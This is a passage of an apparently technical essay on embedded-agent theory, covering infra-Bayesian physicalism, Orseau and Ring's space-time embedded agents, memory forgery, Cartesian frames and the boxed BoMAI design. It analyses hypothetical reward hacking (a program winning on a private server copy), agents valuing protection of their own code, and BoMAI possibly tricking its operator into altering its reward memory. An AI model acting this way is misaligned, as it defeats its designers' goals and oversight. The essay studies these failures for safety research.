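In a test that resembles the delusion box, a robot waters tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered to it. The method kept the robot out of the bucket only when the researchers identified the relevant variable themselves, by supplying a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. The equivalent for the game-playing program would be a model that already separated the board from the message.

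### Valuing the computations that the world runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (the Diffractor of the swimming example), defines the agent's goal further from the input, with a loss that depends on which computations the universe runs and what their results are. One of their reasons is that Cartesian agents give their own input a special status. To a Cartesian agent, "if every pixel of my camera turns black, a constant of physics doubles" is a fairly simple hypothesis, because the pixels are the output of its environment program. In terms of physics, the same hypothesis is very complicated because it has to specify one camera among all the matter in the universe, so throwing a towel over the camera shouldn't make anyone doubt physics.

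A 2025 follow-up, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, explains what it means for the universe to run a computation. It starts with every possible assignment of results to programs, including wrong ones such as 7 × 9 = 42, some of which conflict with what has physically happened. If someone has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator and the display shows 63, only assignments with 63 remain, so the universe has run this computation. If nothing physical depends on the result, several answers remain possible and the universe hasn't run it. An operation called the bridge transform uses the agent's joint beliefs about physics and the results of programs to determine which computations the universe may be running. The agent holds a set of probability assignments and minimises its expected loss under the worst of them.

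With a goal of this kind, the game-playing program's aim would be for the universe to compute a legal game that the program wins. Editing the record or altering the line wouldn't produce such a computation, so neither would help. But in this framework, where a computation runs matters only through its effects on other computations. The program could therefore start a private copy of the server with a weak opponent and win there. To prevent this, the designers would have to tie the goal to this particular opponent, perhaps through the computations in the opponent's brain.

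The agent locates itself in the world by working out which inputs the universe runs its source code on. It can therefore represent the destruction of its code as a physical event, and it has a reason to protect the code if the code would go on to produce computations it values. Because its goal refers to programs and their results, the goal keeps its meaning when the agent's theory of matter changes. Kosoy and Appel achieve this by defining every agent's goals in terms of computations, but the designers still have to specify which computations make up a legal game.

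In the original framework, running more computations can never make things worse, an odd consequence called the monotonicity principle. If the agent cares only about being in a red room or a green room, experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing either one, and experiencing neither must be the worst case. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and the program could never prefer having no game to losing one. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy considers the principle's conflict with this intuition the strongest objection to the framework.

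The principle comes from the original bridge transform, which never rules out that the universe runs every computation. An agent that prepares for the worst would assume that any computation it considers harmful is already running, so it would see no point in trying to prevent it. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* replaces the transform with one that discards such possibilities when nothing in the physics supports them. An agent can then count some computations as harmful and try to stop them from running.

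## Space-time embedded agents, which the environment stores and computes

A robot whose goal is about the flag itself still needs a processor to pursue that goal, and most of the agents so far do their calculations on a machine outside the world. In 2012, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* moved this machine into the world as well. Their theory chooses a program once, before anything happens, rather than an action in every cycle as AIXI does. The world then runs the program, changes it or destroys it. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau describes a block of memory on some computer or robot, where the problem is to find the initial setting of the bits that leads to the best expected future.

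### Scoring programs instead of actions

Orseau and Ring start from Legg's measure of intelligence, the score Υ that a policy earns across all computable environments. One can write it cycle by cycle:

V(π, h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₒ ξ(o | h a) · [r + V(π, h a o)]

After the history h, the policy π takes the action a, and the mixture ξ gives the probability of each observation o. The observation contains the reward r, and the last term is the value of everything that comes later. Υ is the value for an empty history. The measure does not depend on how long an agent takes to calculate. Orseau and Ring point out that a real machine designed according to this measure would compute forever and never act.

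Stuart Russell's concept of bounded optimality, which is older than AIXI, takes time into account. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), fix a machine M and compare only the programs that M can run. In each time step, M runs the program for a short, fixed time. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, M may do nothing or repeat its last action. The bounded-optimal program is

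l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over every program l that M can run,

where E is a set of environments with a probability for each. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. No program can play perfectly there, because one that searched every line of play to the end would lose on time. But the memory has only about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is finite, and at least one of them has the best expected score.

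The best program may be less accurate than a slower one. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can use one of three procedures to read addresses. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their decisions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the 5-second procedure is best, because the 7-second one never finishes in time. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 5-second procedure is still best. It finishes in time in 50% of cases, so it is worth 0.25 on average, while the 7-second procedure finishes in 30% of cases and is worth 0.21.

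Orseau and Ring combine the two definitions. Their agent has a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed number of bits, which hold both its code and its memories. In each cycle it outputs an action and the program it will run in the next cycle. The program receives only the latest observation, so the agent remembers an observation only by writing it into its next program. No algorithm can find the best program of this kind, but that program is computable, since it runs within the limits. The environment still has no access to the agent's program.

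### Space embedding

The next step is to give the environment access to the agent's program. As in Ring and Orseau's earlier model, the agent's current program πₜ proposes a next program π′, and the environment determines which program, πₜ₊₁, the agent has in the next cycle. πₜ₊₁ may be almost identical to π′, but the two might differ because a magnet flipped some bits or an engineer installed an update overnight.

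Separate channels for actions and observations are now unnecessary. When the robot's camera takes a picture, the environment writes the picture into πₜ₊₁. When the robot moves its arm, it writes a command into π′, and the arm's electronics read it from there. Both are changes to memory that the agent and the environment share. The value of a program becomes

V(h πₜ) = Σ_{π′} πₜ(π′) Σ_{πₜ₊₁} ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h πₜ π′) · [γₜ · u + V(h πₜ π′ πₜ₊₁)],

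where h is the sequence of earlier programs and proposals, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the proposal into πₜ₊₁. The utility u lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the whole sequence so far, including πₜ₊₁. The weight γₜ determines how much the cycle counts, and the weights of all cycles add up to 1. They replace the condition in *Universal Intelligence* that an environment's total reward never exceeds 1.

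Suppose the robot's present program has a utility of 0.5 a day. An engineer offers an update that raises this to 0.8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ruins the memory, reducing utility to 0. The update's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a day, so a program that accepts it scores higher than one that refuses. AIXI can't make this comparison. Orseau and Ring say that AIXItl and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can't predict such changes to their code either. They add that a special protocol could let a Gödel machine adopt outside code if the code came with a proof that it was better.

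Shared memory also rules out a guarantee of long-run performance that Cartesian agents can have. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* defines a policy as strongly asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a given class. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that a Cartesian agent with a bounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal. For space-embedded agents, Orseau and Ring observe that no reward-seeking agent does asymptotically as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent π, there is an environment that reads the agent's code and always gives a reward of 0 to π and 1 to every other agent.

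An embedded environment can respond differently to two programs that act alike but differ in a single unused line of code, which a Cartesian environment can't do because it receives only actions.

The result seems less damaging to a theory that averages over environments. An environment that singles out a particular 1,000-bit program with no shorter description has to contain about 1,000 bits about it, so a simplicity prior gives that environment a weight of around 2^(−1000). But real environments can discriminate by rules with much shorter descriptions. A rival company's server might refuse every program that carries a certain manufacturer's signature, and designers would have good reason to consider that.

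### Memories that the environment can rewrite

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper from the same year, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory but not its code. They begin with an agent that trusts its memory and ask whether unlimited computing power would let it detect a forgery.

The robot could sometimes detect that its record had been altered. Suppose the record says it opened the left shutter on Tuesday, but when the robot applies its rule to the recorded observations, it finds that it would have chosen the right shutter. If its actions always follow its rule, the record must be false. Hardened AIXI recalculates its past choices in the same way but attributes any mismatch to interference with its actions. If both its actions and its record were open to interference, a robot could not tell from the mismatch alone whether a magnet had moved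 its arm or altered its record.

The environment can forge the record without creating such mismatches. Suppose it lets the record grow by ten cycles, deletes the last five, changes the final observation that remains, and then repeats the process. Every recorded action is one that the robot would have taken, so the record looks genuine. After 1,000 cycles, the environment has forged the record about 100 times, and the robot remembers only about 500 cycles. The robot has also revealed more information than it knows, because the environment saw what it did in the cycles it forgot.

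A reliable clock would reveal the missing cycles, so the environment would have to write a false history of the right length. To do that, it must predict what the agent would have done in that history. Orseau and Ring argue that this is possible for the prediction-seeker and the reward-seeker, because in some environments their behaviour eventually settles into a computable pattern. For example, the environment could prepare two complete histories, one in which every observation is 0 and one in which every observation is 1. Once the agent behaves predictably in both, the environment can swap one history for the other in every cycle without the agent ever finding a mismatch.

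The knowledge-seeker seems harder to fool. If the environment could always predict the agent's actions, it could hide the differences between two possible worlds by confining them to actions the agent never takes. That would contradict the proof that this agent eventually learns what it can. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can forge the agent's history only a finite number of times. They offer this as an argument rather than a proof, since some systematic rewriting of the history might produce a consistent forgery without predicting anything.

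Encrypting the record would help only where the environment lets the agent control what is in its memory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers a more hopeful case, in which the agent has a small secure memory and a large vulnerable one. The secure memory could hold the keys for authentication codes that reveal changes to the rest. The agent would then have a strong reason to protect the secure memory. This is a practical improvement, but it restores a small part of the Cartesian boundary.

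Orseau and Ring also prove that some environments defeat every agent that chooses deterministically. Suppose a robot has two buttons. The environment notes which one it presses in the second cycle. From the third cycle on, it gives a reward of 0 and restores the same memory whenever the robot presses that button again. Pressing the other button earns 1. A deterministic robot with the same memory always presses the same button, so it gets 0 forever. A robot that tosses a coin gets an average of ½. (The paper gives the random agent's average as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. In the environment it describes, the average is 1 − 1/|A|, which is the same only for two actions.)

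AIXI never needs to choose randomly, because its record grows in every cycle and it can learn to switch buttons. The theorem resembles the fact that a predictable player of matching pennies can lose every round. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* reports software experiments in which two such players used tables to learn each other's habits. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Hibbard found that, over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the memory and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable.

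But the random robot does better than the deterministic one only if the environment can't predict or fix the coin toss.

An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a stranger problem, because it doesn't know what it has done or even what time it is. Orseau and Ring propose judging environments by how readily they produce the memory m that the agent now finds. For an environment q that ignores the agent's actions, the probability is

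P(m | q) = Σ γₜ / Γ, summing over every cycle t in which q produces m,

where Γ is the sum of all the weights γₜ. Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A "stuck" environment that produces m in every cycle gives it a probability of 1, and a "counting" environment that produces it only in the third cycle gives it ⅛. If both were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now think it eight times as likely that it is in the stuck one. The formula favours early cycles because equal weights over infinitely many cycles would not add up to a finite number.

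Actions make this much harder. To choose one, the agent has to simulate what it would do next, but its simulated successor won't know its own past, so it has to consider all the ways it might have reached that point. Past and future depend on each other, so the calculation never ends. Orseau and Ring avoid this endless calculation by averaging over every sequence of actions that any policy could have taken. They suspect there is no perfect, canonical way to assign the probabilities for this average.

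### The environment runs the agent

A space-embedded agent still has a Cartesian privilege, because an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs its code. Space-time embedding removes that device. A robot's processor is then part of the environment, and the robot can calculate only as fast as the processor allows, so the theory no longer needs a separate limit on computing steps per cycle.

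Mathematically, the change is small. In the space-embedded equation, the agent's program gives the probability of each proposal π′, and ρ then gives the probability of the actual next program. If the environment runs the agent, both are physical events that ρ can describe. Orseau and Ring merge them into a single step, which gives

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

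π* = arg max V(π₁), over every initial program π₁ of at most l bits.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| π₁ | The program that the designers write into memory at the start |
| πₜ | What the environment has made of it by step t |
| π* | The best initial program |
| ρ | The probability of each possible next state, given everything so far |
| u | The utility of the sequence up to and including step t |
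| γₜ | The weight of step t |
| V | The expected total of weighted utility still to come |
| l | The greatest length of the initial program, in bits |

AIXI's formula has a max for every future cycle, but the formula for space-time embedded agents has a single arg max at the start, followed only by sums over what the environment may do. It therefore doesn't include the assumption that the agent will choose well after the anvil falls. If the anvil crushes the robot's memory, the next πₜ is a crushed memory, and ρ gives the probabilities of what happens to it from then on.

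Orseau and Ring suggest imagining a single machine with several tapes, instead of Hutter's two machines with separate work tapes. The agent starts out as the symbols on one tape, which the machine uses like its other work tapes.

The limit l applies only to the initial program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, because the designers know nothing yet about the environment and a longer program can always prepare for more possibilities. The limit represents the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. Later versions need no limit in the equation, because the environment determines how much memory the agent gains or loses. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that a finite environment would make even the initial limit unnecessary.

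### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. This rule is enough to carry out any computation. Small patterns called gliders can also travel across the grid and disrupt whatever they hit.

The designers set the cells in a square of at most l cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. One pattern within the square is the "heart". The utility is 1 at every step while the heart is intact and 0 once a glider has destroyed it. This setup is close to Ring and Orseau's survival agent, except that no outside device runs the agent.

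Suppose a bare heart lasts 100 steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise lasts only 10. If every step counts equally, its expected score is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28.

A heart with a shield of other cells lasts 100 steps with probability 0.6 and otherwise 10, so its score is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64.

The recursive equation gives the same results. For each heart, the first 10 steps have a probability of 1, and the remaining 90 have a probability of 0.2 for the bare heart and 0.6 for the shielded one, so the scores are 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 and 10 + 0.6 × 90 = 64. Weights that add up to 1 would turn these into 0.28 and 0.64 without changing the ranking. The Game of Life is deterministic, so the probabilities express only the designers' uncertainty about the surrounding cells.

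The best design depends on how many cells the designers can write. Suppose the heart takes up 16 cells, the shielded heart 100, and a pattern that detects gliders and moves out of their way 400. If the moving pattern lasts 100 steps with probability 0.9 and 10 steps otherwise, its score is 91. The best of the three is then the bare heart with a limit of 16 cells, the shielded heart with 100, and the moving pattern with 400.

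The cells of the shielded heart contain no count of the steps it has survived, no description of a heart, and no preference for survival over destruction. The goal is in the function u, which the designers use to compare patterns, and the winning pattern need not represent it. Russell and Subramanian likewise treat utility as external to the agent, as the definition of the designer's problem. Some good programs may contain an explicit goal, but only if doing so improves their score.

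This separates a design's quality from how it works, perhaps more than a measure of intelligence should. If the safest heart were inside a large inert block, the block would rank above every pattern that learned or planned. Orseau and Ring expect that survival may require learning about the environment and reacting to it intelligently, provided l is large enough. But this depends on the gliders, and in a quiet region of the grid an inert pattern could be the best one.

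### Where the agent ends

At the start, the agent is the square that the designers filled in. A few steps later, its cells and their neighbours have affected each other, so the boundary may blur or disappear. The heart may even drift out of the original square. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest thinking of πₜ as a window on whatever part of the environment the utility function uses. The window can cover the whole grid, so designers could, for example, look for the initial square that leads to the most live cells anywhere.

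A wide window also allows utility to continue after the agent is destroyed, so the framework easily accommodates Dai's example of the parent with life insurance. If the utility is 1 at each step while a second heart, far from the first, is intact, a design that sacrifices its own square to protect the second heart could score highest.

The mathematics no longer contains a fixed definition of death. Death might mean that the heart has broken, that the original cells have changed, or that nothing on the grid still carries out the initial program. If the heart drifts away intact, the agent is alive by the first definition and dead by the second. The choice of definition doesn't affect the score, because the equation contains only a sequence of states and their utilities. Orseau and Ring consider it a strength that people can at least discuss such questions formally. They also mention the question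 of which environments would most probably have produced a given intelligent program. That question can't be asked within a Cartesian theory, where the agent exists from the first cycle.

Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, applies the equation to copying and uploading minds. He replaces each πₜ with a description of the whole state of a brain. Sensory input alone would be too little, he argues, because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. For ρ he uses Solomonoff's prior, updated on the person's present state a. He then derives a weight for the utility of any other state b, which is roughly proportional to

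2^(−K(b | a)),

where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a. All else being equal, a person should give a state that takes 10 extra bits to specify about a thousandth of the weight. Identity thus becomes a matter of degree, with no need to decide which of two copies is the original.

The result depends heavily on Leuenberger's assumptions that physics is deterministic and that each brain state contains its own utility, and several steps of the derivation are only approximate. He doesn't explain how a person's choice could influence a sequence that a program has already determined, and leaves readers to treat this as they treat the ordinary paradox of free will.

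### A ranking without a method

Orseau and Ring concede that their framework could look like a step backwards for narrow AI, which handles a single kind of task. In Russell's model of the mail sorter, a letter arrives, and the system makes a calculation and then a decision. The embedded equation hides this loop in a sequence of memory states, and an engineer would have to work out which bits came from the scanner and which control the bins.

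The framework handles some cases that a Cartesian one cannot. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) argues that Legg and Hutter's measure cannot represent his Heating Up game, which involves a heat-sensitive box of prizes. Space-time embedding can score each program by what happens when the hardware in the room runs it. A program that takes one prize scores 1, and one that overheats while reversing the hash scores 0. A program that reverses the hash without overheating scores 10, if the hardware makes that possible. Soares also asks what it would mean for a deterministic agent to output something that it doesn't. This question does not arise for the equation, because it compares different initial programs instead of different actions by the same program.

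But this requires knowing how the room works, and in general it requires knowing ρ. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", by which they mean the universe we live in. Soares objects that ρ must already contain the designers' beliefs about the world, so the framework explains little about how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* similarly objects that the framework gives no way to compute ρ and so can't be the basis of a solution. These objections seem right. In the heart example, the result depended entirely on the probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, which had to be found without the equation.

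Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal prior biased by whatever relevant knowledge people have. Even with such a prior, the result depends on how ρ treats the designers' choice. Suppose the square is equally likely to be in a calm region of the grid or a busy one. Every heart survives in a calm region. In a busy one, a shielded heart survives half the time and a bare heart never does. The designers should therefore expect a bare heart to survive with probability 0.5 and a shielded one with probability 0.75. But suppose that shields usually form in busy regions, so that under ρ a shield is evidence that the region is busy, with probability 0.9, and a bare heart is evidence that it is calm, also with probability 0.9. The shielded heart's chance of survival then appears to be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the bare heart's appears to be 0.9. Joint AIXI makes the same mistake with the shutters.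 The equation allows both calculations, but only the first helps someone who is free to choose the pattern.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which keeps more of AIXI's structure. Orseau had heard similar complaints by 2013. In the interview with MIRI, he agreed that the framework also covers stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing. He replied that the world is like this too, since an AI system that copies itself and spreads over many computers and robots may have no clear identity as a single agent. Some people found the framework too hard to use, and he attributed that difficulty to the real world.

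This defends the framework's realism well, but its usefulness less well. AIXI's few assumptions about how agents and environments interact made it possible to prove error bounds, Pareto optimality and the results about death. The best-known formal result for the embedded version is the negative result that no agent does well everywhere.

The equation also provides no practical way to design an agent. With a limit of only 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidate programs, and comparing them exactly would mean following each one through all its possible futures. AIXI's formula is impossible to compute too, but it describes how the agent reasons, whereas the embedded equation doesn't describe how the best program reasons. Orseau and Ring present this as an advantage for handling self-reference. An embedded agent that calculates the effects of its actions changes the world by calculating,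 so it would have to take its own calculation into account. In their framework, the best program does this to whatever extent is useful. But the designers face the same difficulty, because their search for the best program also takes place in the world that ρ describes.

An embedded agent can't simply copy AIXI's method on a smaller scale. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. Checking them takes the predictor more than t steps, so any program that simulates a world containing the predictor must also take more than t steps. The predictor therefore assigns its own existence a probability of zero. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) say in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that Orseau and Ring's embedded extension of AIXI did not consider learning with limited capacity.

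As an alternative, Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a self-modelling agent, which learns to predict its own performance as it learns to predict the world. It calculates from its history how valuable its earlier actions turned out to be, and trains a model to estimate the value of new ones. In principle, it could learn from experience that more memory or a faster processor tends to improve its results, without simulating a better version of itself. Hibbard argues that this isn't circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models of itself and its environment. However, he brings back separate sets of actions and observations to make the values computable.

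## When an agent can be treated as separate from its world

A separation like Hibbard's is harmless if it is physically accurate, meaning that the outside world can affect the agent's memory and computation only through the agent's observations. Lewandowski and colleagues state this condition exactly and prove its consequences.

### An agent made of cells

They begin with a universal-local environment, a world that contains the agent. It consists of cells, each holding one of a few symbols, and only finitely many cells are non-blank at any time. The world is universal because its rule can carry out any computation, and local because every cell follows the same rule and its next symbol depends only on a small, fixed neighbourhood. Conway's Game of Life, where Orseau and Ring placed their heart, meets both requirements.

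An agent in such a world has internal cells θ, input cells x and output cells y. In each cycle, which may take k steps of the world, it produces

y = π(x, θ) and θ′ = u(x, θ).

The rule π determines the output, and the rule u updates the internal state. A cycle can take many steps because a pattern of cells usually needs many steps to carry out one step of a program.

The boundary of a block of cells consists of all the cells outside it that can affect it within a given number of steps. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step. A 10 by 10 block therefore has a boundary of 12² − 10² = 44 cells for one step, 20² − 10² = 300 for five steps, and 2,010² − 10² = 4,040,000 for 1,000 steps. The boundary grows because the 44 adjacent cells help determine the block's next state, but their own next states depend on cells further out.

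Lewandowski and colleagues assume that the agent's input cells are exactly the boundary of its internal state for one cycle. They prove that the agent is then equivalent to an ordinary policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment that an agent can see only in part. This holds because the internal state after k steps depends only on its earlier state and the boundary cells. If those cells are the input, the function u fully describes this dependence.

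A Cartesian description of an embedded agent can therefore be exactly right. But the condition is easy to meet formally, because anyone can pick a block of cells in the Game of Life and call the cells around it the input. Even an empty block then has a policy. A glider that destroys the pattern inside the block also arrives through the surrounding cells, so it counts as an input, and the block keeps the same π and u in a different internal state.

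This suggests that separation alone doesn't cause the anvil problem. A designer who knew a robot's π and u could calculate that it would do nothing after the anvil landed. AIXI gets this wrong because its formula adds the assumption that it will choose the best action after every possible input.

### What gets past the input in a real computer

Robot designers usually decide what counts as input before they build the robot. If they count only camera images and rewards, treating the robot as separate from its world requires that nothing else affect its memory or processor.

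| Influence | How it gets past the input | What would restore the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | Causes errors in the processor | Reliable cooling, or counting temperature as input |
| Hardware fault | Flips bits in memory | Hardware that corrects every such error |
| Shared memory | Another program overwrites the agent's data | Separate memory, or counting the other program's writes as input |
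| Operator's edit | Replaces the stored code | Counting the edit as input |
| Agent's own writes | Change a file that later loads as its code | Counting the file as part of the internal state |

Counting temperature as an input makes the theorem apply again, but it doesn't help the agent plan. If no sensor measures the temperature, the agent's update rule depends on a variable that its learning algorithm never receives as data.

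The agent's own files can fall on either side of the boundary. If a robot saves notes to a disk and reads them back through its ordinary input, the disk is part of the environment, like a paper notebook. If the robot loads a file from the disk as its code, the file is part of its internal state, and the designers must treat anything else that can write to the file as a source of input. Designers of real AI systems have already made mistakes about such boundaries.

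A small leak between the agent and its world may not matter for a short task. If a fault changes the robot's memory once in a million cycles on average, the Cartesian model has about a 99.9% chance of holding for 1,000 cycles, but only about a 37% chance for a million. These figures assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect the fault rate. If the robot discovers that its tasks go faster next to a strong magnet, it may work there more often, and a fault rate measured elsewhere is then a poor guide to how long the model will hold.

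### The limits of a finite agent

An agent that meets the boundary condition still has a finite memory, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that it therefore can't produce some patterns of behaviour. A 10 by 10 block in the Game of Life has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer period. The world around it doesn't have this limit because it has unlimited cells.

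They also propose a measure called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where K is again the length of the shortest program. An agent that always does the same thing scores about 0, because its future is simple. One that tosses coins also scores about 0, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. The highest possible score lies between αC and C, up to a constant, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction below 1.

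Lewandowski and colleagues treat interactivity as a measure of the ability to keep adapting. This seems doubtful, because a machine that plays a random 1,000-bit recording in a loop can score about 1,000 without learning anything.

In their experiment, a network received only its own previous action as input, while a linear predictor was trained to forecast its later actions. The network had to find actions that the predictor would get wrong if it stopped learning but right if it continued. Deep linear networks maintained their scores and did better with more layers, while the scores of deep nonlinear networks collapsed. The experiment tests continual learning but not the boundary condition, because nothing in it interfered with the networks' memory.

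### Several boundaries around one machine

The boundary condition may hold for several ways of dividing the same system. For example, a program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before its neural network processes it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step can count as part of the agent or the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the theory's guarantees can change.

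Jiang's example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program doesn't distinguish between the situations and always predicts 0.5. One standard guarantee on its average reward is the best achievable average minus twice the square root of the prediction's mean squared error. If the environment reports A or B and the agent discards the difference, the error is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. If the environment discards the difference, the agent faces a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, so its prediction is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. The program's actual average reward is 0.5 in both cases. Jiang derives a guarantee that gives 0.5 wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn.

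These boundaries are interchangeable only because nothing interferes with the step between them. Suppose a magnet could corrupt the chip that shrinks the image. If the chip is part of the environment, the agent receives a strange observation, which a Cartesian model can represent. If the chip is part of the agent, the magnet changes the agent's computation without going through its input.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more broadly that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices about where its boundary lies, what causes its actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of doing so. For the boundary, they draw on Jiang and on Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?*, and use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick.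 As Harutyunyan noted, the boundary could plausibly include the stick or leave it out. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control and understanding.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong for the boundary, because someone who wants to predict a robot near a magnet will do better with some boundaries than with others. They mention predictive power as a possible way to choose, and they present their argument as philosophical, without a formal proof.

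### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, developed a mathematical theory of such choices. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and an environment. The same set of worlds can have many frames, each dividing it differently into an agent and an environment.

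*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's original post, gives an example with an umbrella. In the version below, a meteor may strike before the agent is born.

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun | Meteor strike |
| Leave umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun | Meteor strike |

An agent controls a fact if it can make sure the fact is true and can also make sure it is false. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella if the frame has no meteor column. Adding that column leaves the agent controlling nothing, although it can still ensure that either it has an umbrella or a meteor strikes. A frame can therefore include worlds in which the agent never exists, as Bensinger wanted a naturalized agent's hypotheses to do.

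Frames also define observation in terms of the agent's options. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. To observe rain, the agent in the table would need more options, such as "take the umbrella only if it rains".

Garrabrant proves that, as long as at least one environment is possible, no agent can observe a fact that it controls. Suppose an agent controlled whether it had an umbrella and could also observe whether it had one. It could then choose to leave the umbrella if it has one and take it if it doesn't, which is impossible.

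The theory also relates larger agents to smaller ones. A company can be one agent, with its sales department as a subagent. A person who has made a commitment can be a subagent of the person they were before, because the commitment removes some options. But every frame assumes that its agent chooses freely, and none describes the hardware that makes the choice. The theory lets people move the Cartesian boundary, but it doesn't provide a test of whether something outside the boundary, such as a magnet, can alter the agent's hardware.

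### Modelling both sides at once

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (August 2026) compared three models of the same interaction in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions, and an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the sequences that the agent and its environment produce together.

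In one example, the environment contains a hidden coin. The agent can toss it again or leave it alone, and after either action it gets a noisy reading of which side is up. Suppose 10% of readings are wrong. After one reading of heads, the chance of heads is 90%. After two it is 98.8%, and after three 99.9%. Each further reading of heads changes the forecast slightly, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the agent never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, the joint model of agent and environment needs only five states.

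Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model always determines how the environment responds to the actions the agent might actually take. For any other action, the restricted model they derive from it records only that the action never occurs, so it is a poor guide for choosing actions. An agent that never jumps into the sea could have a perfect joint model and still not know whether it would swim if it jumped in.

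### A room with one door

Engineers could also try to build a world in which a convenient boundary is accurate. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents the boxed myopic agent, or BoMAI, designed for the sealed room that Cohen described on the podcast. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and a human operator types in an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are set to 0 before the door opens.

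Because BoMAI cares only about the current episode's rewards, it has nothing to gain from power outside, provided it understands its situation.

But the computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and BoMAI might come to suspect that its real reward is whatever this cell eventually contains. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model of its reward fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does. Cohen's distal and proximal models pose the same problem.

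Cohen and colleagues address this with a prior that penalises memory use during an episode. Each model has ℓ cells of memory for its calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world is frozen during the episode has to simulate only the room. A model that also simulates outside events and their effects on reward needs extra cells. If the first model needs 1,000 cells and the second needs 1,010, the factor favours the first by about 1,000 to 1 when β = ½ and by 10²⁰ to 1 when β = 1/100.

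BoMAI always plans with its single most probable model. A model is called benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the episode's actions have influenced. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models provably approaches 1. BoMAI also provably ends up earning at least about as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in exploratory episodes that become rarer over time. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the BoMAI work, notes that no other single algorithm had been shown to have both properties.

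The argument for safety depends on these assumptions:

- BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.
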